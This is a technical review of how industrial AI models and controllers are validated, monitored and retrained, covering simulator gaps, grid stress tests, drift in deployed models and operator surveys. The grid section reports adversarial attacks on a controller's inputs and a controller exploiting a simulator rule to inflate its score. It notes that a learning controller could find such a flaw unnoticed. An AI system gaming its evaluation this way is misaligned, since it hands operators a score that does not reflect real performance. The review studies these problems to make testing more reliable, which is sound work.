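The faults that the simulator could not reproduce may matter more for re-validation. It reproduced only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. It could imitate a wrong setting for heat, pressure or flow, but not foaming, sensor noise or sensor drift, and it left out start-up and shutdown. A candidate could therefore pass every test in this simulator without being tested on sensor drift or start-up, and start-up is the condition on which version 3.3 of the generator model failed. Engineers could add drift to the simulated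 readings afterwards, but this would be realistic only for sensors that no controller uses, because a controller responds to a false reading and changes the process.

Werner and colleagues left training and testing anomaly detectors to later work, so the paired runs don't yet show how much a detector's results would change between simulated and real data. The change could be large. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* reports that methods with excellent results on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process did very poorly in preliminary tests on this column, but gives no figures. The drop in F1 that Hartung and colleagues measured on the Straubing column doesn't measure this change, because their simulator represented a different process.

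A plant can check its simulator by running the incumbent model in it, because it already knows how often that model makes errors in reality. If version 3.2 makes errors in 10% of real cases but in only 2% of simulated ones, the simulator is too easy, and a candidate's 2% error rate there is no reason for confidence. If the two figures agree, the engineers have some evidence that the simulator is realistic, at least for conditions the plant has already experienced.

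### From simulator to equipment

Most of the direct evidence about controllers comes from robots and particle accelerators. Engineers often train controllers in a simulator by trial and error and then move them to the machine, as ENEOS did for its distillation column.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, names two causes of the gap between simulator and machine. The simulator may model the physics incorrectly from the start, or the machine may change while the simulator stays the same. Accelerators change with temperature, with radiation damage and as their parts settle. A simulator that matched the equipment at installation can go out of date just as a model can, so engineers need to check it again before each round of re-validation.

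Most simulators assume that a command takes effect at once, but real machinery responds with a delay, as *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) points out. Suppose a valve needs eight seconds to open and its controller issues a correction every second. In a simulator without the delay, the first correction works and the controller stops. In the plant, the correction has no immediate effect. The controller keeps opening the valve and then has to close it again, so the flow may swing back and forth.

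One remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's properties during training so that the controller learns to cope with many possible machines. The accelerator survey cites two groups that moved controllers to real accelerators this way with little or no further training. The method worked less well in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (Kawachi, 2025), which tested a two-wheeled balancing robot with a high-ratio gearbox. A controller trained with randomisation alone kept oscillating on the real robot. Kawachi then measured how the robot responded in simple experiments and penalised a second controller during training for departing from those measurements. The second controller settled on the real robot in about the same time as in the simulator. The result comes from one inexpensive robot, but it suggests that a few measurements on the actual equipment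 can help more than randomising the simulator over a wider range.

*Tune to Learn* (2026) shows how to put a number on the gap. The researchers started a robot arm and its simulated copy in the same position, ran the same controller on both, and calculated

E = ‖q_sim − q_real‖² + ‖v_sim − v_real‖²

where q is the position of the joints and v their speed. They averaged E over 30 runs on the real arm for each controller setting. A plant could do the same with temperatures and flows during a planned change in load. Because the formula adds quantities with different units, the result is useful for comparing simulators of one machine but not for comparing different machines.

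Some researchers offer mathematical guarantees instead. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) calculate a limit on how far a simple mathematical model can depart from a detailed simulator, including in states they haven't tested. A controller that allows for this limit should also work in the simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to systems with random disturbances. Both guarantees concern the gap between two pieces of software, so they extend to a plant only if the simulator matches the plant, and someone still has to measure that.

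### Stress tests on simulated grids

Grid operators can't test a new controller by causing blackouts, so researchers stress-test controllers on simulated networks. Many run these tests in Grid2Op, a free simulator used in a series of competitions.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a trained controller on a small grid with 14 connection points. They falsified the readings the controller received but did not change the grid. In the first kind of test, random readings went missing or became wrong for about half an hour at a time. In the second, a program shifted every reading by up to 10% in whichever direction made the controller's best action look least attractive. In the third, an attacker trained by trial and error chose when to interfere and which readings to change.

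The controller's reward and the time before a grid failure mostly stayed above 90% of their normal values under the first two, over 35 runs of up to four weeks each. Both fell below 30% under the trained attacker. A utility that tested a controller only with random sensor faults could therefore approve one that a deliberate attack would defeat.

However, besides timing its attacks better, the trained attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which the second program couldn't do. A simple range check would probably catch many of these values, so the controller might do much better with an ordinary input monitor. Tjhay and colleagues didn't test that combination. They also don't say what score should be required for certification, which an operator would need to know to set a pass rule.

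A controller can also do well by exploiting a rule of the simulator. In the competition that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, simulated attackers disconnect power lines, but the simulator cancels an attack on a region if one of its vulnerable lines is already off. Their controller therefore keeps one such line switched off in each of the three regions. Over 764 scenarios, it suffered 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios. Without this trick, it suffered 2,378 attacks and completed 679. A real attacker could disconnect a different line, and the grid would then be missing two.

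Krame Kadurha and colleagues designed the trick and explain it openly. A controller that learns by trial and error might find a similar flaw without anyone noticing, and its score would look better. Engineers can guard against this by changing the simulator's arbitrary rules between training and testing, and by asking a grid operator to explain any odd behavior by the controller, such as keeping a line off for no physical reason.

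A stress test that finds no effect can be hard to interpret. *FLARE* (2026) tested language-model agents that restore power on a simulated distribution line. The researchers changed the line's layout, local generation and load, and found no consistent loss of performance. They say this doesn't prove the agents would cope with other changes. A separate check had blocked 15,706 of the agents' proposals, 15,142 of which would have been unsafe. No unsafe action reached the simulated line, in large part because of this check, so a utility would need to repeat the tests if it replaced either the agent or the check.

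None of these tests used a real grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes moving from Grid2Op to real networks as a significant open challenge.

### Updating often and validating every version

CISA's advice to validate models before deployment conflicts with its advice to keep updating them, because each update changes the model that the operator validated. If the waterworks updates its chlorine model every month, no version runs for more than about 720 hours, so none can reach the 30,000 failure-free hours that the managers want. A month of the generator model's forecasts takes 60 days to score, and by then monthly updates would have produced two newer versions.

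Simulation can remove part of the conflict. Twenty computers, each running at 100 times real speed, could simulate 30,000 hours in 15 hours. But if the waterworks updated the model because the river water had changed, the simulator must be updated to reflect that change too. Otherwise the test uses last year's water conditions and might reject a candidate that works better in the current ones.

The simplest approach is to update the model only on a schedule, for example during the annual overhaul. Engineers then run a full set of tests on every version, but the model becomes less accurate between updates. Suppose its error rate is 8% just after an update and rises by half a percentage point a month. With annual updates, the error rate reaches 14% and averages 11%. With quarterly updates it averages about 8.8%, but the engineers have to do four rounds of tests a year. They also need a procedure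 for urgent updates, which will tend to get the least testing when conditions are changing fastest.

Another option is to approve a type of change in advance, as European law allows for high-risk systems that keep learning. The engineers keep the model's inputs, design and training method fixed, while a program retrains it every month and releases any version that passes automatic tests. This keeps the model current, but nobody examines the individual versions, so the tests have to catch every fault, including those caused by contaminated training data.

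Here the engineers validate the updating procedure. They can run it on past data as if each month were the present and count how often it would have released a bad version. Three years of records give only 36 updates. If all 36 were good, the chance of a bad release could still be as high as 8% per update, which would mean at least one bad release in most years.

Small losses can also build up unnoticed. The rule for the generator model allows two extra errors in any one operating condition, as long as the total doesn't rise. If every monthly version made two more errors than the one before on generators that start often, and two fewer in steady running, the model would make 24 more errors on those generators after a year and still have passed every test. The program should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the incumbent.

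The remaining option is to freeze the model and add a limited correction that adapts, as Zong and colleagues did with their soft sensor. Suppose the generator model issues a warning at a score of 65, and the correction can move the score by at most 10 points. The correction then cannot change the decision for scores below 55 or above 75. The engineers can find the most harm the correction could do by testing the model with the correction at both limits.

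The same limit prevents the correction from compensating for a large change. If the new bearings required a reduction of 30 points, the model would keep giving false warnings until the engineers retrained it. Testing the two limits is not enough for a model that controls equipment, because a control loop that is stable at both limits can still oscillate if the correction keeps moving between them. The engineers would have to simulate the correction as it adapts, with the same delays as the real plant.

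## Records from deployed models: drift, retraining and failures

The faster a model loses accuracy, the more often a plant has to update it and repeat its tests. Much of the evidence on how quickly this happens comes from replays of old records. A replay can show how a model would have aged, but nobody acted on its predictions. Records of models in service are scarcer. They include electricity-demand forecasts from the 2020 lockdowns and a few AI controllers, though suppliers provided much of the information about the controllers.

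### How fast accuracy decays

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined 32 datasets with four common types of model and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data, left it unchanged for a randomly chosen time, and then calculated

E_rel = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error just after training)

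A value of 2 means that the squared error had doubled. Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the pairs.

The data covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the weather in Basel. None of it came from an industrial plant. The airports probably resemble each other, as do the shares, so the 128 pairs are closer to four independent cases. The 91% is the share of pairs that got worse and doesn't measure by how much, so a plant can't use it to plan its updates.

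Some models lost accuracy gradually, while others worked well for a year and then deteriorated abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. A plant choosing between two models equally good at installation could test both on its own past records to see which stays accurate longer.

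The expected error of a frozen model depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, P(X, y), and not on the model's age. A lasting rise in error therefore means that the distribution has changed, even if a chart of the data looks steady. Vela and colleagues go too far when they argue that this ageing is a different phenomenon from drift because they chose datasets without abrupt changes.

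Their results illustrate the limits of monitoring inputs alone. Some models stayed accurate while their data drifted, and others failed without any obvious change in theirs.

### Wafers and chemical batches

Semiconductor production provides longer industrial series. Measuring every wafer is slow and expensive, so factories use soft sensors, models that estimate a wafer's dimensions from temperatures, pressures and gas flows. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such models on two datasets from an etching process, of 899 and 5,798 wafers, in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*. Several of the researchers work at Samsung.

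Each model was trained on the first 25% of the wafers, and the next 5% were used to choose its settings. The following 10% served as an early test and the last 60% as a late one. The table shows the root mean square error.

| Model | Dataset 1, early | Dataset 1, late | Dataset 2, early | Dataset 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, never updated | 0.17 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Transformer (a neural network), never updated | 0.18 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
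| Linear model, refitted to recent wafers | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Frozen linear model with running corrections | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The fixed linear model's error rose more than sevenfold in the first dataset. It barely rose in the second, but only because the model was already less accurate in the early test than always guessing the average. Even the best method explained only 21% of the variation among the later wafers in that dataset. Updating a model can therefore prevent further decline without making the model good enough to use.

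Choi and colleagues' method, in the last row, leaves the main model frozen and adds two corrections. One adjusts the weight of certain sensor features. The other keeps a running average of recent errors for each machine and chamber, so if the latest wafers from a chamber came out larger than predicted, it raises the next prediction. Most of the gain on the first dataset came from this second correction. Without it, the late error was 1.23, almost as high as with no updating at all.

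This correction depends on knowing the model's errors. Choi and colleagues assumed that the true measurement arrives after each wafer and before the next prediction, but they also note that factories typically measure only a sample of wafers. If a factory measured one wafer in 25, up to 24 could pass after a sudden change before the correction reacted. The delay can be longer in process plants, where new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days, according to Zong and colleagues.

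The correction also has no fixed cap, unlike the one Zong and colleagues proposed, so if the measuring instrument gave wrong readings, the estimates would shift toward them.

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, studied how often to retrain a model that predicts the quality of each batch of a product from its raw materials. They used five years of records from the chemical company Merck, covering about 1,200 batches of a product for chip factories. In that time, a supplier moved production of one material to another site, and the material's measurements changed so much that the old and new batches barely overlapped on a chart.

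Gao and colleagues called a prediction poor if its error exceeded half the width of the plant's control limits, the range in which the quality measurement should fall. Retraining every 100 batches, or roughly every seven months, helped only slightly. Retraining every five batches, or about every ten days, worked much better. In one comparison, it eliminated about 80% of the out-of-range predictions, but in the wider benchmark it reduced poor predictions by 25–30% after the supplier's move and by 10–15% under gradual drift.

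Retraining sometimes made predictions worse. Under gradual drift, a model retrained every 100 batches on only the latest 100 could produce up to 40% more mediocre or poor predictions than one that was never retrained. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the particular batches in the training window. A model retrained on all earlier batches was steadier under gradual drift, but the model trained on only the latest 100 adapted slightly better to the supplier's move.

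They recommend retraining every five batches without changing the algorithm's settings. Adjusting the settings each time reduced poor predictions by a further 10 to 20 percentage points but made training take 40–60% longer. A factory that makes three or four batches a week can probably handle the extra computing, so the stronger reason not to adjust the settings is that the results were less consistent. Testing is a bigger problem with the five-batch schedule, which would have produced about 220 versions over the five years, far too many for engineers to validate by hand.

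Gao and colleagues also had the model give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Single-number predictions identified only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the control limits, while a warning whenever the range crossed a limit identified over 80%. But with frequent retraining, the ranges were about half as wide as the band between the control limits. If the ranges are centred on the prediction, any prediction outside the middle half of that band would trigger a warning, so an operator would need to know how many good batches the rule also flags. The ranges were least reliable near the upper limit, where errors matter most.

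### A worn machine or a recalibrated sensor

Engineers use some models to predict how a healthy wind turbine should behave, and treat a growing gap between prediction and measurement as a sign of wear. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) followed turbines over several years and found yearly trends in this gap. It attributes one trend to periodic recalibration of the monitoring system by Vestas, the manufacturer, and another to degradation of the turbine itself.

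Recalibrating a sensor calls for a new baseline, while a mechanical fault needs repair. The researchers inferred some of the recalibrations from the data. They concluded that someone had probably recalibrated the blade-load sensors because the signals changed substantially before 2018. A dated maintenance log entry would have shown whether this was correct.

*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) deals with a similar problem on ships. A model predicts the temperature of a motor's windings, and a reading well above the prediction suggests overheating. If a healthy motor starts to run slightly warmer than predicted, the detector raises false alarms. The proposed remedy is to add an adjustment to the prediction, on demand or continuously, instead of retraining the whole model.

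The researchers tested it on data from working ships, with simulated overheating and a mixture of real and simulated drift. Detection improved when the average shifted suddenly. However, continuous adjustment could also hide a fault that develops slowly, because a motor that warms by a fraction of a degree each week looks much like drift. On-demand adjustment gives an engineer a chance to inspect the motor first.

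### Demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

The lockdowns of 2020 were close to a natural experiment, because people's behaviour changed within days while the forecasting models stayed the same. EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up the separate effects of factors such as temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), who all work at EDF, tested a model of this kind fitted to data up to August 2019.

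The model's average error was 1.39% from September 2019 to 15 March 2020. It rose to 4.83% in the following month and was still 3.12% between 16 April and 7 June. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the rise from Sunday to Monday. With most businesses closed, demand on every day resembled a Saturday's, and the model kept forecasting too much.

Grid operators noticed such changes almost immediately. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia, saw the morning peak arrive one to two hours late on 17–19 March, and the evening peak was about 5% lower than expected, according to S&P Global. But these changes were easy to notice because meters measure actual demand almost at once and the cause was widely reported. Operators of a model that predicts bearing failures have neither advantage, so this quick response is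 weak evidence that operators would notice less obvious drift.

The errors cost money but caused no blackouts in the cases on record. *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020) reported in mid-April that PJM and MISO, another large American grid operator, had seen larger errors but no effect on reliability. MISO had mostly forecast too much demand, which means paying power stations to stand ready unnecessarily. Its managers were more worried about the recovery, when a model that had adjusted to low demand might forecast too little and leave them short of supply.

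Obst and colleagues compared ways to correct the French model. The table shows the average error of some of them.

| Correction | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Treat every day as a Saturday | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Copy the changes seen in Italy | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Adaptive weights | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive weights, with the lockdown date | 2.73% | 1.62% |
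| Fine-tune the model on lockdown data | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted mix of 12 forecasts | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The adaptive weights come from a Kalman filter, a method that updates an estimate after each new observation. It keeps the model's effects but changes how much each one counts. For a single weight, the update is

new weight = old weight + g × error, where g = P / (P + σ²)

P is the filter's uncertainty about the weight, and σ² is the random noise in demand. After years of steady data, P is small. The filter corrects only about 1% of each error if P is 1% of σ², compared with half if P equals σ². Obst and colleagues raised P at the start of the lockdown. A version that assumed constant weights and was not given the lockdown's start date had an error of 4.81% in the first month, almost the same as with no correction.

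The filter therefore gained a lot from one well-known fact. Industrial plants often have similar information they could use in the same way, such as the date of an overhaul or a change of supplier. A date alone may not be enough, though. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) added the lockdown dates in hindsight to forecasts for France and Germany. Average errors fell in France, but a model that adapted to recent data still had the lowest average error.

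The Italian data helped most in the first two days, because Italy had locked down a week earlier and France had almost no lockdown data of its own. Later, Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and using the Italian correction became worse than using none. A company with several similar plants could transfer a correction from the first plant that changes, as long as it soon replaces that correction with one based on local data.

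The Saturday forecast was poor by itself, but adding it to the weighted mix reduced the mix's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. It underestimated demand while the other forecasts overestimated it, so their errors partly cancelled.

Obst and colleagues made these comparisons afterwards, using actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so live results would have been somewhat worse. A forecaster in March 2020 also couldn't have known which correction would work best. The weighted mix reduces this problem because it automatically gives more weight to the forecasts that have recently been most accurate.

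Alonge and Edelson (2020), in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, compared the 30-minute errors of the production model at New York's grid operator, NYISO, with those of a separate "COVID Model", much as a plant might compare a candidate model with its current one. NYISO (2020) also gave the actual weather to models fitted only to data up to February, and treated the gap between their output and real demand as the effect of the pandemic. A plant could keep a frozen version of its model to estimate the effect of a disruption in the same way, although NYISO warned that its own frozen models lacked the latest response to weather.

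### Four years on a distillation column

The best-documented AI controller in a chemical plant is the one ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa installed on the distillation column at Yokkaichi. It began controlling the valves only after simulator training and six months of operator review, with limits and a fallback in place. During development, engineers trained the model further if they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy saving was unclear. All results below are company figures.

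The first test ran for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over manually and the column made no substandard product. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that takeovers would average fewer than one every 280 hours, or about 12 days.

The operators were less comfortable with the AI than the absence of takeovers suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The absence of takeovers therefore depended partly on people leaving the controller on despite their doubts, which makes it a less independent measure of the model's quality. Leaving it on turned out to be right, but doing the same with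 a failing controller would be dangerous.

The companies' accounts of the maintenance stop that followed are hard to reconcile. In its 2023 press release, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. In its later customer story, it reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the stop, and that engineers had modified it using data from the first test. Both could be true if the old version still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway, or if Yokogawa was referring to a later stop in the press release. Until the companies clarify this, the column is weak evidence that a controller can keep working after changes to a plant without an update.

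ENEOS now reports more than four years of routine operation without model-related problems, through regular shutdowns and daily changes in the feedstock. This record is far more informative than 35 days, but it covers at least two versions of the model, so it does not show how any single version performs over four years. Engineers would also need to know what counted as a model-related problem, and how often a limit or an operator overrode the controller. The staff were building another version to hold the liquid level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and planned to return to the current version if the new one failed.

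The companies also claim that the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with earlier operation under manual control. A difference that large is unlikely to be ordinary week-to-week variation, but other causes could have contributed, such as cleaner heat exchangers, a different production rate or closer attention from engineers during a prominent project.

### Cooling systems with a comparison group

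Controllers of large cooling systems have been tested more strictly, in live operation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes experiments that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems. The companies report energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the 9% saving came from a university's chiller plant and the 13% saving from a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The engineers trained the controller offline on existing data because letting it explore in a live building would have been expensive and unsafe. The trained controller recommended setpoints to the existing controllers and returned control to the building's normal operating sequence when it could find no safe action.

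Both sites ran A/B tests against Trane's own rule-based controller under similar conditions. Hot weather or a full building would affect both controllers, so the comparison removes much of the uncertainty that remains about ENEOS's steam result. The savings are also much smaller than the 40% ENEOS claims. The processes are too different for the figures to show that ENEOS's claim is inflated, but a 9% saving would be hard to establish without a comparison group.

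Suppose a plant's weekly energy use varies by 10% (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the controller. The plant would need about 20 weeks under each of the two controllers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% saving at the usual 5% significance level. It should alternate the controllers in short blocks instead of running one all winter and the other all summer. The calculation assumes that weeks are independent, so a plant whose feedstock changes slowly would need longer.

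These experiments ran for a limited time, and the 2026 survey distinguishes them from a broad, lasting rollout. They provide good evidence that the controller saves energy, but much less about how it would perform after years of wear. The ENEOS run, by contrast, was long but had no concurrent comparison.

This work began in Google's data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system there that collects data from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the effects of possible cooling actions, and the system chooses the one that uses the least energy within safety constraints. The review calls this reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as a confirmed case without a public primary source, because a controller that picks actions by predicting their effects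 may not have learned by trial and error.

The type of controller affects how engineers would re-validate the system. With a predictive controller, they can compare each predicted temperature with the measured one and keep a running record of accuracy. A controller that learned its actions directly may not predict temperatures, in which case engineers have to judge it by its effect on energy and safety.

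### Which check would have caught each problem

The known problems in these records are losses of accuracy, not accidents. None involved deliberate manipulation, so a red team looking for attacks would probably have missed most of them. The table gives a judgement on the other two checks, anomaly detection and re-validation.

| Case | What changed | Monitoring | Re-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French demand forecasts | Daily behaviour | Would catch the errors within days | Could expose the weakness beforehand, if someone simulated a general shutdown |
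| Merck's batches | A supplier's production site | Would catch the new raw-material data | Would catch the errors, if the plant repeated its tests after the move |
| Samsung's wafers, first dataset | A sudden shift in the measured dimension | Would catch it if the factory measured wafers often enough | Unlikely to catch it before the shift |
| Wind turbines | Sensor calibration, wear or both | Would catch a change but not its cause | Would help after a recorded recalibration |

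The Merck case has the simplest remedy, because the plant presumably knew about the supplier's move. A rule requiring re-validation after any change of supplier would have caught the problem without new technology. For the French forecasts, simulating a week in which every working day looked like a Saturday would have exposed the same weakness, without engineers having to imagine a pandemic.

Monitoring looks effective in this table partly because researchers could document these problems only after someone measured the right answer. A generator model that misses a failure, or whose warnings lead crews to replace good bearings, may never produce a clear case.

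### Why failures leave few public traces

Several ordinary practices keep model failures out of public records. If a generator's bearing fails without warning, the maintenance crew correctly records a bearing failure, but nobody adds that a model had forecast a healthy month. A later search of the plant's records for AI failures will therefore find nothing. The wind-turbine researchers had a milder version of this problem when they had to infer past recalibrations from the signals.

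People also correct a model's mistakes before those mistakes cause harm. EDF's experts, for example, had to correct the forecasts during the first weeks of the lockdown. An archive of only the corrected forecasts would make the model look better than it was. A controller would also look better than it was if operators switched it off for an hour and nobody logged the reason.

Confidentiality keeps further cases out of the published record. Choi and colleagues were reporting a successful method, yet they could not publish the original sensor signals from the wafer factories and released anonymised features instead. A company has even less reason to publish details of a model that ruined a product or tripped a turbine, especially if customers or insurers might read them.

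When publication is voluntary, companies are also more likely to report successes than failures. Suppose 20 plants install similar controllers, 15 remove them within a year, and the other five appear in the supplier's customer stories. Every public record would describe a controller that works, although three-quarters of the installations failed. The real proportion of industrial controllers that fail is unknown, and the ENEOS case can't help estimate it, however reliable that controller may be.

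From December 2027, operators of high-risk infrastructure models in the EU will have to report serious incidents. That should reveal some failures, but a forecast that slowly gets worse is unlikely to qualify unless it leads to serious harm. A plant can do more for its own records by adding one field to the maintenance form, where the crew would enter after every equipment failure what the model predicted, which version made the prediction, and whether anyone overruled it.

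## Surveys and workshops: what operators do in practice

Plants rarely publish records of how their models perform, so researchers also ask people how they maintain those models. Most of the industrial surveys from 2026 were about security, while the surveys of people who maintain models mostly covered ordinary software teams. There appears to be no public survey in which the engineers responsible for industrial models report how often they retrain them, what prompts retraining, who approves the new version, or whether anyone red-teams it first.

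### What SANS found

The most relevant industrial survey is one that Michael Hoffman wrote up for the SANS Institute. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announces a webcast on the results, lists a sponsor, probably OPSWAT, which sells security products for industrial sites and whose director of product marketing presented with Hoffman. Neither the announcement nor the press coverage gives the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The sample size matters because a result of 26% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points if 100 people answered, and about three if 1,000 did.

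Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether theirs could.

The two 26% figures cover only organisations with an operational deployment. Even if every pilot is counted as an operational deployment, only about 10% of all the organisations surveyed (26% of 37%) know that their AI can write to control systems, and about another 10% are unsure whether it can.

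Some of the uncertainty may come from who answered, because a security analyst might not know what the control engineers know. But the engineers might not know either, because, according to Hoffman's report, these systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

Only 18% of respondents were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and 55% were somewhat confident. The question was about attackers who use AI, so the answers are little evidence of whether a plant would notice that its own model had gone wrong. Reported confidence is also weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

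### Why unknown write access undermines all three checks

Suppose an installer, while testing the connection, gave the cloud account of a utility's generator model permission to change setpoints, and nobody removed that permission. The utility believes that the model can only read data.

A red team that believes the model is read-only will look for bad advice, such as a missed bearing failure. It won't try to change the generator's load through the cloud account, which could do far more damage. It might even attack the live model, thinking that the test can't move any equipment.

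Monitoring will be too lax, because the plant won't have the command limits and fast fallback needed for a model that controls the process. The log may also omit the model's commands, because nobody expects the model to issue any.

Re-validation will rely on replaying old records, which isn't enough for a model that can issue commands. Shadow mode also becomes dangerous if the candidate model can write to the controllers, because the test then puts it into operation unplanned.

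To find out whether an AI system can write to controllers, engineers can list the permissions of every account it uses and check which connections the firewalls allow. On a testbed, they can try to write a harmless value to a spare address in a controller. A gateway that physically lets data flow only outwards would prevent writes through that connection, but the vendor may have another one for remote maintenance.

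Few organisations seem to have systematically examined what their AI systems' decisions could affect. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect the physical process, safety or continued operation. However, the survey was mainly about AI for cybersecurity, so it may not reflect how plants treat their forecasting and control models.

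### Red-teaming and manual control

The same survey comes closest to measuring how common red-teaming is for industrial AI. Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because someone had tested them.

A separate SANS survey covered the security of the whole plant. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 14% of security leaders reported routine technical validation, such as red-teaming or hunting for intruders already in the network. Another 43% called this work ad hoc or said major parts were missing. Such validation may not include attacks on AI models, so the share of organisations that routinely red-team their industrial models is probably below 14%. SANS warns that its sample of leaders was small.

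The survey also raises doubts about how well plants could fall back on manual operation. Every leader who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the company's office IT, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. But of the 696 practitioners in the main survey, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% didn't know.

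The gap between leaders and practitioners is partly due to differences in the questions. A plant might manage a day by hand but not 48 hours, so both groups could be right. The 40% who didn't know are harder to explain, since they could find out by running a drill. Leaders said their tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, required IT security staff to take part 83% of the time but plant managers and frontline operators only 58% of the time.

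Losing an AI model is less serious than losing central control, because the plant can usually go back to conventional automation. Manual skill matters if that automation depends on the same faulty sensor as the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 33% of organisations are deploying AI or automation to cover possible staff shortages. If a model takes over the work of an experienced operator who then leaves, the plant may lose the person who could have run it without the model.

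### The NIST workshops

NIST collected complaints about monitoring from people who work with AI of all kinds. It ran three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, put the total attendance at over 250, although their figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. They sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

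| Category | What it measures | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Drift; missing ground truth |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides a steady service | Logs scattered across several systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | The effort of collecting user feedback |
| Security | Weaknesses to attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
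| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Complex, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Tracking models that anyone can download and run |

The main focus was generative AI, such as language models, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. They don't list the Department of Energy among the federal bodies that attended. The results are therefore weak evidence about power plants, but three of the obstacles clearly apply there too.

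Attendees asked how to detect that a model has become stale, and what effect quick interventions have on detecting drift. For example, if engineers adjust the generator model's scores every week to match recent outcomes, the error of the adjusted scores may stay low while the underlying model gets steadily worse. The engineers should therefore also track the size of their adjustments.

Rao and colleagues point to research on monitoring with fewer ground-truth labels. If a plant can inspect only a few bearings a month and chooses only those with high risk scores, it will learn about false warnings but not about missed failures. It should therefore reserve some inspections for bearings that the model scores as low risk.

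Mistakes are hard to reconstruct when the logs are spread across several systems. The data historian may hold the generator's vibration readings, while the vendor's cloud holds the risk score and the maintenance system holds the repair record. If the systems' clocks differ by a few minutes, an engineer could match a score to the wrong reading. Giving each forecast a unique ID and storing that ID in all three systems would avoid this.

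Attendees also said that it can be unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly, and that some organisations may skip monitoring because of the cost. The workshops can't show how common these problems are, because NIST asked for gaps and barriers, and people whose monitoring worked well had little reason to mention it. The quotations come from notes rather than recordings.

### How software teams monitor and retrain

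General surveys of machine-learning practitioners give figures on monitoring that seem inconsistent at first. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 77% of whom monitored their systems in use. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) estimates that only about 39% of models in production have any monitoring.

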